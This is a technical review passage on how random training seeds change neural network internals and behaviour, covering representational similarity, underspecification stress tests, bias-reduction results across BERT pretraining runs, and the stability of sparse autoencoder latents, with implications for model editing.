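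Even within one training run, the subspace that probes use for a concept keeps shifting. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the angle between these subspaces at consecutive checkpoints was still around 20 degrees at the end of training, though some of that may come from refitting the probes. Erasing a single direction that is 20 degrees off would leave about a third of the concept's component (sin 20° ≈ 0.34).

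The two outlier runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model, were the only ones of the fifty whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. To find out when they diverged from the other runs, van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint's weights with statistics such as their overall size and variance, then used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five phases. The other eight runs at this size passed through the phases in order. The two outliers entered the third phase early, skipped the fourth and later returned to an earlier phase. They departed from the usual order long before their test scores dropped. Phases learned from most of the smaller model sizes identified the same two runs, but reliable prediction required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

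A team that tests an edit on three of the ten runs, picked at random, has a 47% chance of missing both outliers. Two outliers in ten runs is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. None of these experiments edited a model, so they don't show whether an edit would work differently on an outlier.

### The same kind of algorithm with different details

Networks can also share a method of calculation without sharing neurons or directions. Researchers can test this on small models trained on group operations, because they can work out the whole algorithm such a model uses. A group operation combines two elements into a third, like adding hours on a clock. Gurnee and colleagues cite a 2023 study of these models by Chughtai and colleagues, which found "mixed evidence" for universality. The models used algorithms from one family, but the version varied between runs.

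Arithmetic on a twelve-hour clock shows how this can happen. A network can represent each hour as an angle, with 30 degrees per hour, and add the angles. Seven plus six gives 210 + 180 = 390 degrees, which is the same angle as 30 degrees, or one o'clock. A network can also use 150 degrees per hour. The sum is then 1,050 + 900 = 1,950 degrees, which is the same angle as 150 degrees, again one o'clock. Both versions add angles and always give the right answer, but an edit built for one would fail on the other. For example, removing the 30-degree version would disable a network that relies on it but would not affect a network that uses only the 150-degree version.

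### How much do networks converge?

The evidence for convergence is strongest for whole layers and broad structure. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA reliably identifies corresponding layers in networks with different initial weights. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five image classifiers and compared them using a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions accounting for more of a layer's activity. Wider networks were more alike than narrow ones. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between test accuracy and CCA distance was −0.96, so more similar networks were also more accurate. Networks trained on the true labels were more alike than networks that memorised random labels, as expected if learning something real about the images limits the possible solutions.

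In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence from a tiny language model, a transformer with three million weights trained from four seeds. They measured how changes to each attention head would affect the prediction of many different tokens, then drew a map that places tokens with similar profiles close together. Types of token such as word endings, numbers and spaces tended to occupy the same regions of the map in all four runs, with some differences. This similarity concerns the model's overall organisation, and doesn't mean that a given head does the same job in every run.

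Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) found in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that individual neurons do not converge across independently trained networks, even very wide ones. They paired the neurons of two image classifiers to maximize the agreement between them. Making the networks up to 32 times wider barely changed that agreement. In all but the narrowest networks, neurons matched less well between two trained networks than between two untrained ones.

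These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. CCA can find information that two layers share even when their neurons divide it up differently, while Brown and colleagues required the neurons themselves to match. Wider layers can therefore share more information without their neurons matching more closely.

To test whether a network could work just as well with any rotation of its neurons, Brown and colleagues randomly rotated a layer of a trained classifier, froze it and retrained the later layers. Accuracy dropped substantially, about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. The choice of coordinates therefore matters in layers where each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, but many different choices work equally well. The residual stream is different because it has no such functions.

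Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of a trained network into a new one, froze them and trained the rest from new random weights. Neurons in the two networks matched far better than when the networks shared no layers. This supports the expectation that an edit will carry over more easily between two fine-tuned versions of the same model than between models from separate pretraining runs.

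Much of the disagreement disappears once each result is tied to what it compares:

| Comparison | What has to match | What a good match can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron matching | The activity of single neurons | Differences in how later layers use them |
| Subspace matching | What groups of neurons can express, within a tolerance | Different neurons inside each group |
| CCA | Directions whose values correlate | Rotation and stretching |
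| Linear CKA | The pattern of similarities between inputs | Rotation, and differences in small features |
| Reverse engineering | The steps of the algorithm | Details that the description leaves out |

Independently trained networks are much more alike in what information they hold than in which neurons or directions hold it. This favours procedures that search for a concept afresh in each run. But differences remain even after allowing for rotation and stretching. Morcos and colleagues found that CCA distances in later layers were well above zero even among networks that generalise well. The next section covers the differences in behaviour that can result.

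### Why similar activations don't guarantee similar effects

All the comparisons of neurons and layers so far describe activations. The effect of an edit also depends on what later layers do with them. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out this relationship exactly for networks with two layers and no nonlinear functions. Such a network computes

h = W₁x, then y = W₂h

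where x is the input, h the hidden activations and y the output. For any invertible matrix Q, one can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden activations change, but the output stays the same because Q⁻¹Q cancels out. This leaves so much freedom that Braun and colleagues could make the hidden activations form the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task. They did something similar with a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, whose predicted labels for the training images stayed the same.

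The reverse is also possible. Two networks can have identical hidden activations and different outputs, because only W₂ differs.

For editing, there is an even more awkward case in which both the activations and the outputs are identical. Suppose the hidden layer stores gender twice, so that h = (g, g) for every input. Three networks use it as follows:

- Network A outputs the first entry.
- Network B outputs the second entry.
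- Network C outputs the average of the two.

All three networks output g and have the same hidden activations, so the CKA between any two is 1. Setting the first entry of those activations to zero removes the concept's effect completely in A, which then outputs 0, not at all in B, which still outputs g, and by half in C, which outputs g/2.

This happens because, in the formula that Braun and colleagues derive for all optimal weights, the output weights are free in any direction that the hidden activations never occupy. Without the edit, the activations always lie on the line where the two entries are equal, so the training data cannot determine how the network responds off that line. The edit moves the activations to (0, g), where A, B and C respond differently. Erasing the direction (1, 1), along which the activations vary, would make all three output 0.

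Some pressures during training reduce this freedom. A penalty on large weights would favour C, whose squared output weights add up to 0.5, compared with 1 for A and B. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions that best tolerate random noise in their weights must share one pattern of similarities between inputs, which the training data determine. Solutions that tolerate noisy inputs or perform well on new data need not have this pattern. Braun and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may favour solutions with small weights, which would help explain why separate runs often look alike. Such a tendency would not guarantee that an edit has the same effect in two runs.

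Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that similar representations guarantee similar function, because they define function by the information that an ideal classifier could extract from a layer for a given task. A, B and C are equivalent by that definition, since each hidden layer contains g. But the effect of the edit depends on which copy of g the network's later layers use, which the definition doesn't cover.

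Ding and colleagues propose judging similarity measures by whether they respond to changes that affect function. To test editing in a similar way, we could edit matching components in several runs and check whether the outputs change in the same way. The experiment by Nandan and colleagues comes closest, but they removed all universal neurons together, so it can't show whether a neuron and its partner in another run have the same effect.

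## Models that score alike and behave differently on new inputs

Models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds usually behave much alike on ordinary test data, despite their internal differences. On inputs unlike the training data, they can behave very differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, attribute this to *underspecification*, which means that many models do equally well on the training and test data but behave differently on other inputs. The data don't determine which of these models training produces, so the result depends on the random seed.

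A standard model of an epidemic has the same problem with only two unknowns: the rate β at which an infected person infects others, and the number of days D for which that person stays infectious. In the early weeks nearly everyone can still catch the disease, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. If the growth rate is 0.2 a day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the early data as well as β = 0.7 with D = 2. But the predicted share of the population infected at the peak is 30% with the first pair and 4.5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the starting guess for D, which was arbitrary and did not affect the fit.

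Some failures on new inputs have causes other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink was a real clue in the training photographs, and a model needed it to get the best possible score, so every run would probably learn to use it. Examining a single model can expose such a failure, whereas underspecification produces failures that appear in only some runs.

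### Stress tests

A *stress test* checks behaviour that the ordinary test score doesn't cover. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds:

- Stratified tests score different groups of inputs separately, such as photographs of different skin types.
- Shifted tests change the whole test set, for example by adding artificial snow to every photograph.
- Contrastive tests change one detail of an input, such as "man" to "woman", and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

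Researchers can detect underspecification by training a model several times with different seeds, confirming that the ordinary scores are nearly equal, and then running stress tests. They look at how much the stress-test results vary, whether the ordinary score predicts those results, and whether the models differ by more than chance errors would explain.

They applied this to 50 standard ResNet-50 image classifiers, each trained from scratch on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned a larger classifier, BiT, 30 times from a single pretrained checkpoint. The table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation across models, in percentage points.

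| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 runs | 30 BiT fine-tunings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 models varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Jordan's argument about test sets can't explain this, because each altered set contains 50,000 images. If every model made its errors independently from image to image, the standard deviation would be at most 0.18 points. The correlation between accuracy on ordinary photographs and accuracy on each kind of altered image was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so choosing the best of the 50 models by its ordinary score would not reliably give one that handles pixelation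 well.

The larger classifier had been trained on far more images and was much more accurate on altered photographs, but its accuracy on them still depended on the fine-tuning seed. When the contrast was changed, accuracy varied about twenty times as much across seeds as it did on ordinary photographs.

### A hundred fine-tunings of one language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples, both set by the fine-tuning seed.

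All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 questions and wrong on another 526.

McCoy and colleagues then used a test designed to catch shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This shortcut fails when the subject and object are swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%.

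| Sentences | Correct answer | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Not implied | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra phrase, such as "behind the manager" | Not implied | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive sentence misread as active | Not implied | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Passive sentence read correctly | Implied | 99% | 100% | 100% |

In the third row, almost all the models failed in the same way, treating "The senators were helped by the managers" as implying that the senators helped the managers. Someone who tested only one model would have found this failure, and would have been right to expect it in the others. For subject-object swaps, though, they could have concluded that this recipe produces models with some grasp of who did what to whom, or with none, depending on which model they tested.

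McCoy and colleagues suggest that training data covering more kinds of sentence, or models with stronger built-in preferences between possible solutions, would reduce the variation. Both parts of the fine-tuning seed, the initial weights of the added layer and the order of the examples, can contribute to it. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times for *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* and found that the two parts accounted for about equal variation in ordinary validation scores.

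### New pretraining seeds

All 100 models came from one pretraining run. McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if the pretraining were repeated too, and results from Sellam and colleagues' 25 BERTs support this. After fine-tuning on the same task, two models from the same pretraining run agreed on 93.6% of ordinary questions and 88.3% of questions where the shortcuts give the wrong answer. For models from different pretraining runs, agreement was 3.5 points lower on the ordinary questions, at 90.1%, and 6.4 points lower on the others, at 81.9%.

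Pretraining seeds also affect how far a model relies on gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. For many professions, they checked whether each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking". They then calculated how strongly each model's preference correlated with the real share of women in each profession. A model that ignored gender would have a correlation of about zero.

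The 100 models were about equally good at the task itself. Their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90, but their gender correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, deciding what a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while gender correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research on different types of pronoun system had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed affected the gender correlation about as much as changing the type of system.

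In both tasks, models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other. The F statistics that D'Amour and colleagues report imply that the pretraining seed accounted for about 30% of the variance in gender correlation in the first task and 26% in the second, although five pretraining runs are too few for a precise estimate. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a single stress test result describes one checkpoint, not an architecture or a learning algorithm.

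Sellam and colleagues froze 25 BERT models pretrained with different seeds. On top of each, they trained a small classifier to decide what a pronoun refers to, repeating the training with five seeds. The test had 720 sentences covering 60 occupations, and the bias score was again a correlation with real employment figures. They averaged each BERT model's score over its five classifiers. These averages had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11. If the pretraining seed made no difference, the standard deviation would be only about 0.05.

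These two figures are enough to estimate the variances T and E from the earlier formulas, with T now the variance due to the pretraining seed and E the variance due to the classifier's seed:

T + E/5 = 0.11² and (T + E)/5 = 0.05²

The solution is T ≈ 0.012 and E ≈ 0.0005, which gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.96. Because the published figures are rounded, the true correlation could be as low as two-thirds. Either way, most of the variation came from pretraining. This may be partly because BERT was frozen, so training the classifier couldn't change what BERT had learned.

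Sellam and colleagues trained 25 classifiers on each of several BERT models pretrained with different seeds. The bias score averaged 0.368 for one seed and 0.571 for another, a difference too large to attribute to differences among the classifiers or the choice of occupations (p = 0.009).

### A bias intervention on 25 pretraining runs

Sellam and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias in all 25 models with *counterfactual data augmentation*, which randomly swaps male and female pronouns in the training text to weaken associations such as the one between "nurse" and "she". Few interventions have been tested across so many pretraining seeds. After the original two million training steps, the team trained each BERT for another 50,000 on the altered text, and then trained five classifiers on each as before.

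The average bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261. (The starting average differs from the 0.45 above because the calculation was different.) Resampling both models and occupations gave a p-value of 0.001. Accuracy fell from 62.6% to 62.3%, which was not a statistically significant change.

The choice of which models to compare matters because individual bias scores varied widely. They ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 before the intervention and from about 0.0 to 0.4 afterwards, so some treated models were more biased than some untreated ones. If both groups had a standard deviation of 0.11, a treated model would look more biased than an untreated model from a different pretraining run about 15% of the time, even though the method reduces bias on average. Sellam and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each model with its own earlier version. Bias fell for most seeds, though not all.

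Twenty-five new BERTs pretrained entirely on altered text had an average bias score of 0.192. As described earlier, their comparison with the models given the shorter treatment was inconclusive, so the shorter treatment may be nearly as good while using much less compute.

The study had no comparison group trained for 50,000 more steps on unaltered text, so the extra training might account for some of the improvement. Sellam and colleagues also measured bias and accuracy on only one set of sentences, and didn't test whether the treatment harmed other abilities or whether the bias survived in other kinds of text. The results are still good evidence that the method reduces this measure of bias for this training recipe.

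Sellam and colleagues have released the 25 original models, so other teams can test their own edits on them without repeating the pretraining, which took about four and a half days per model on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

### Equal pretraining loss, unequal results after fine-tuning

Many edits work by training a model further, so it matters whether models from different pretraining runs respond to further training in the same way. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied this with 278 pretraining runs that differed only in their seed. The models were tiny, with six layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream. Their artificial task was to predict statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, with each city identified only by a code. To do this well, a model has to learn something like a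 map.

Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, finding the angle between the line joining the first two of four cities and the line joining the last two. The four cities in each training example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed cities from both regions, and answers within 10 degrees of the true angle counted as correct.

The 278 models' final pretraining losses, which measure prediction error, were all within 5% of one another. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and 216 of them scored 0.205 or less. That threshold is just above the best score of models whose pretraining never related the two regions. Most of the 278 still did well on new questions within one region, with a median accuracy of 0.89.

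Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of which models would generalise well. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 that generalised best. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from checkpoints with almost exactly the same pretraining loss, and accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

They fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each to separate the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance, but they had chosen these models to cover the whole range of results, which inflates the figure. A replication with 43 randomly chosen pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds for each gave 73.6%. Differences between typical runs were modest, with a standard deviation of 0.036 between pretraining seeds and 0.021 between fine-tunings of the same model, so a few unusually good runs account for much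 of the range of 0.07 to 0.50.

No single part of the pretraining seed explained success. Yang and Park took ten runs, paired each run's initial weights with the data order of each of the other nine, and pretrained a model for each of the 90 pairs. A run's original result did not predict how well its initial weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other initial weights.

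They also tested whether the models' internal representations were the cause. They trained two poor models to reproduce a good model's layer-five activations, and kept this objective during fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27. Training the same two models to reproduce the good model's outputs instead left both at 0.07, although their outputs became more like the good model's. Two models can therefore make very similar predictions and still respond differently to the same further training.

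Real language models showed smaller differences. Yang and Park took models from ten pretraining runs at each of two sizes in the PolyPythias collection, fine-tuned them on invented facts, then asked them questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% for the models with 160 million weights and from 30% to 54% for those with 410 million. This comparison used only one fine-tuning seed per model, so some of the spread may come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

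Which prompts a model refuses also depends on its pretraining run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how closely models agreed on which prompts to refuse, using a correlation corrected for sampling noise. The correlation averaged 0.984 between post-trained copies of one pretraining run, 0.811 between models with different pretraining seeds, and 0.779 between models with different data recipes.

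### Side effects and leaks of an edit

An edit that passes its main test can still have side effects, such as damage to an unrelated skill, or leak, so that supposedly removed knowledge comes back when someone asks in an unexpected way. Developers are most likely to miss these failures on inputs unlike those they used to build and check the edit, and training runs also tend to differ most on such inputs. Side effects and leaks may therefore vary more between runs than the edit's main effect does.

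None of these experiments measured that. Models that differ before an edit may still respond to it in the same direction. Bias fell in most of the 25 BERTs, for example, although their starting scores were far apart. An edit could also make models more alike by removing a shortcut that only some of them had learned. Variation between unedited models is a reason to test edits on several runs, but it can't be used to predict the results.

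A suitable test would run the same stress tests on each model before and after the edit and compare the changes. It should include several kinds of stress test, because D'Amour and colleagues found that a language model's result on one was usually a poor predictor of its results on the others. It should also include enough models to catch problems that appear in only some runs. If an edit leaks in one run out of five, a study of a single model has an 80% chance of missing the leak, compared with 51% for three models and 11% for ten.

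## How sparse autoencoder features change with the seed

Two searches for the same concept in the same trained model can give different results. Many such searches use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which itself has to be trained. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn quite different features, even if only the seeds used to train them differ. The effect of switching off one feature may then depend on which SAE is used.

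### How an SAE splits up an activation

An SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent, or often simply a feature. For an activation h, the SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), then ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step, encoding, gives one number per latent, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The second step, decoding, multiplies each latent's direction by its number and adds up the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

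‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sparsity penalty)

In a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and penalizing the sum of the entries of z keeps most of them at zero. A TopK SAE needs no penalty because it keeps only the k largest entries. For example, a TopK SAE for GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream might have 16,384 latents, with 64 active on each token.

A researcher switches off latent i by subtracting its contribution, zᵢ times its direction, from the activation and running the later layers on the result.

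An SAE's latents, like neurons, come in an arbitrary order, so researchers match latents between two SAEs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They either match each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE or find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The two methods usually give similar results.

### Thirty per cent shared, or a score of 0.80

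Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count a latent as shared between two SAEs if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors both pair it with the same latent, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this strict test, only 30% of latents were shared between two seeds in TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. The figure was 42% in SAEs with 32,000 latents for the much smaller Pythia 160M. The two Pythia SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

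Training more SAEs reduced the number of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds for Pythia 160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these latents were easy to interpret, so a clear meaning doesn't guarantee that a latent will reappear with another seed. One, for example, was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

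Four months later, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reported much better agreement in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. Their measure, PW-MCC, matches the latents of two SAEs one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarity between the decoder directions in each pair. TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M scored 0.80.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
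|---|---|---|
| What the figure means | Share of latents that pass a threshold | Average cosine over all pairs |
| Vectors compared | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Latents per SAE | 32,000 and 131,000 | 16,000 |
| Result | 42% and 30% | 0.80 |

PW-MCC is the average cosine between matched latents, so we can't infer from a score of 0.80 what share of latents match closely. Every pair might have a cosine of 0.8, or about a third might match perfectly while the rest fall just short of 0.7. From the average alone, the share of pairs above 0.7 could be anything from about a third to 100%. Song and colleagues also report that 83% of their pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% could have reached 0.7. They chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC, so an untuned SAE would probably score lower.

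Agreement between seeds also depends on the size of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger SAEs, and an experiment by Song and colleagues on artificial data suggests a reason. When they gave TopK SAEs twice as many latents as there were true features, the SAEs matched the true features well (0.95) but matched one another less well (0.77), because different seeds used the spare latents differently. SAEs with only a tenth as many latents as true features matched one another even less (0.60), since each could learn only some of the features. Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, so researchers can't simply set the dictionary to the right size.

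The two papers' results also conflict on which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU and an L1 penalty than with TopK, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) agree with Paulo and Belrose in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The table below gives some of their results for GPT-2. A stable latent reappears in at least 95% of other SAEs, and an unstable one in at most 5%. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces.

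| SAE design | Latents active per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU design's greater stability comes with less accurate reconstruction. Many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs were hardly ever active, and such latents match poorly and lower the average. They also worked with Pythia, whereas both comparisons that found ReLU more stable used GPT-2. A team that needs to know how stable SAEs are on its own model should train at least a second one and measure the overlap, rather than rely on a design's reputation.

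### What the unstable latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. All 96 saw the same data in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many latents reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

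They then compared the two extremes by removing random sets of stable or unstable latents. They removed four times as many unstable latents because these are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones). Even so, removing the unstable latents barely worsened explained variance or the model's next-token prediction, while removing the stable ones did much more damage to both. Stable latents thus carry most of the information the SAE needs to reconstruct activations and the model needs to predict text.

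Stable and unstable latents also activate on different things. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable latents. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 32.0% of those of stable ones. Typical unstable latents activate on words starting with "Div" or on the surname Gordon, while typical stable latents activate on reflexive pronouns or on phrases such as "no longer".

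An unstable latent could still matter for erasure. The removal test measured average effects on general text, where any one surname is rare. A team removing a model's knowledge of a person called Gordon cares about text that mentions Gordon, where the same latent might have a large effect. Gerasimov and colleagues didn't test this.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappear with a new seed, but the region of activation space they cover does. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions covered by one SAE's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other SAEs. SAEs trained with different seeds seem to divide up the same region differently.

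Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial data generated from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Of these features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, though the SAEs covered much the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

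The region that unstable latents share in GPT-2 is also far larger than a plane. By the paper's measure of effective dimension, it covers about 59 to 65% of the 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. Stable latents cover about 80%. Erasing the whole shared region would therefore severely damage the model. Erasing only the target concept requires finding the much smaller part of the region that holds it, and these results don't show how to do that.

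Longer training makes more latents stable across seeds, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion training tokens, ten times the usual number. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any latents were stable, yet automatic descriptions of them could still score well. Checking whether latents recur across seeds is therefore useful even when their descriptions are plausible.

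### Predicting stability from a single SAE

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single SAE which latents would recur under other seeds, in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M with three seeds and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs, again with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

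The best single predictor of whether a latent recurred across seeds was crowding, the average cosine similarity between its direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. More crowded latents were more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected the reverse, reasoning that SAEs trained with different seeds would all have to learn an isolated direction but could more easily learn different directions in a crowded region.

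A predictor's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5. Crowding scored 0.816, how often the latent is active scored 0.610, and a combination of six simple statistics scored 0.869. A predictor fitted on Pythia 70M worked almost as well on Pythia 160M and 410M, and somewhat less well on GPT-2.

Lim and colleagues found that matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of almost zero. This is evidence against the possibility that crowded latents only seem stable because a dense region always contains some latent with a cosine above 0.7. Lim and colleagues didn't test whether removing one latent in a matched pair has the same effect as removing the other.

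About 64% of latents were stable in these SAEs when k was 64. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) also trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, but with twice as many latents. Fewer than 10% of latents had a close match by decoder direction, and fewer than 2% passed a stricter test that also uses encoder vectors. Differences in training may account for much of this gap. Among the latents that were clearly stable or clearly unstable in the SAEs of Lim and colleagues, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million training tokens to 76% after a billion. A published overlap figure is therefore a poor predictor of the overlap in another team's SAEs, even for the same layer of the same model.

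Jedryszek and Crook raised the strictly shared portion of features to about 35% by adding a penalty on large weights. With k at 40, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents in use. They suspect that training a smaller SAE would have given much of the same benefit.

### Switching off one latent

Suppose a concept lies along the unit vector c = (0.8, 0.6), and two SAEs trained with different seeds learn different pairs of latents that span the same plane. Removing a latent's direction from c reduces c's squared length by the square of their dot product. In the first SAE, the latent closer to c is (1, 0), and removing it takes away 0.8² = 0.64 of the squared length. In the second, the closer latent is (1, 1)/√2, and removing it takes away (1.4/√2)² = 0.98.

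| | Latents | Removed with the best latent | Removed with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 64% | 100% |
| Second SAE | (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 | 98% | 100% |

A team using the second SAE might report that one latent holds the concept, while a team using the first would find that removing one latent leaves more than a third of it. Both results would be correct for the SAE used. If the seed turned the pair of latents to a random angle, removing the better latent would remove between 50% and 100% of c, and 82% on average. Even the 2% that remains after removing one latent from the second SAE may be enough for a newly fitted probe to detect the concept.

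Matching the latents makes the problem worse in this example. The best one-to-one pairing matches (1, 0) in the first SAE with (1, −1)/√2 in the second. Their cosine similarity is 0.707, just above the usual threshold of 0.7, so they would count as the same feature. Yet removing the first latent removes 64% of c, while removing its match removes 2%.

Removing both latents makes the result independent of the seed, but it also removes everything else in the plane. For an unrelated concept in the plane at right angles to c, removing the first SAE's best latent erases 36% of the concept and removing the second's erases 2%, while removing both erases all of it. Removing a larger group of latents therefore erases the target concept more reliably but risks more damage to the rest of the model. Methods that use labelled examples to calculate which directions to remove don't depend on which latents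 an SAE learns, though they have other problems.

A team that switches off one latent can claim that the edit had a particular effect with that SAE. To claim that the model stores the concept in a single feature, the team would have to find a similar latent in SAEs trained with other seeds and get the same effect by switching it off.

### Removing matched latents in practice

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) ran this kind of comparison on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders, which turn images into lists of numbers. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs with different seeds, picked 128 latents from each SAE and matched each with one latent in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. Li then removed each latent, separately removed its partner, and compared how the encoder's output changed. A pair passed if the two changes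 differed by at most half the size of the change from removing the original latent.

| Encoder and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed | Latents that passed with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

When Li shuffled the partners, no pair passed, so the successes were not due to chance. Dictionary size again seems to matter. In an earlier trial on layer 11 of DINOv2, which used SAEs with 6,144 latents, 41% of pairs passed, compared with 70% for SAEs with half as many latents.

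A similar direction was not enough to pass. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 still failed. Two latents can add nearly the same direction but be active on different parts of an image, or with different strengths. Li gives a formula for the squared error at the edited layer, relative to the first latent's contribution:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

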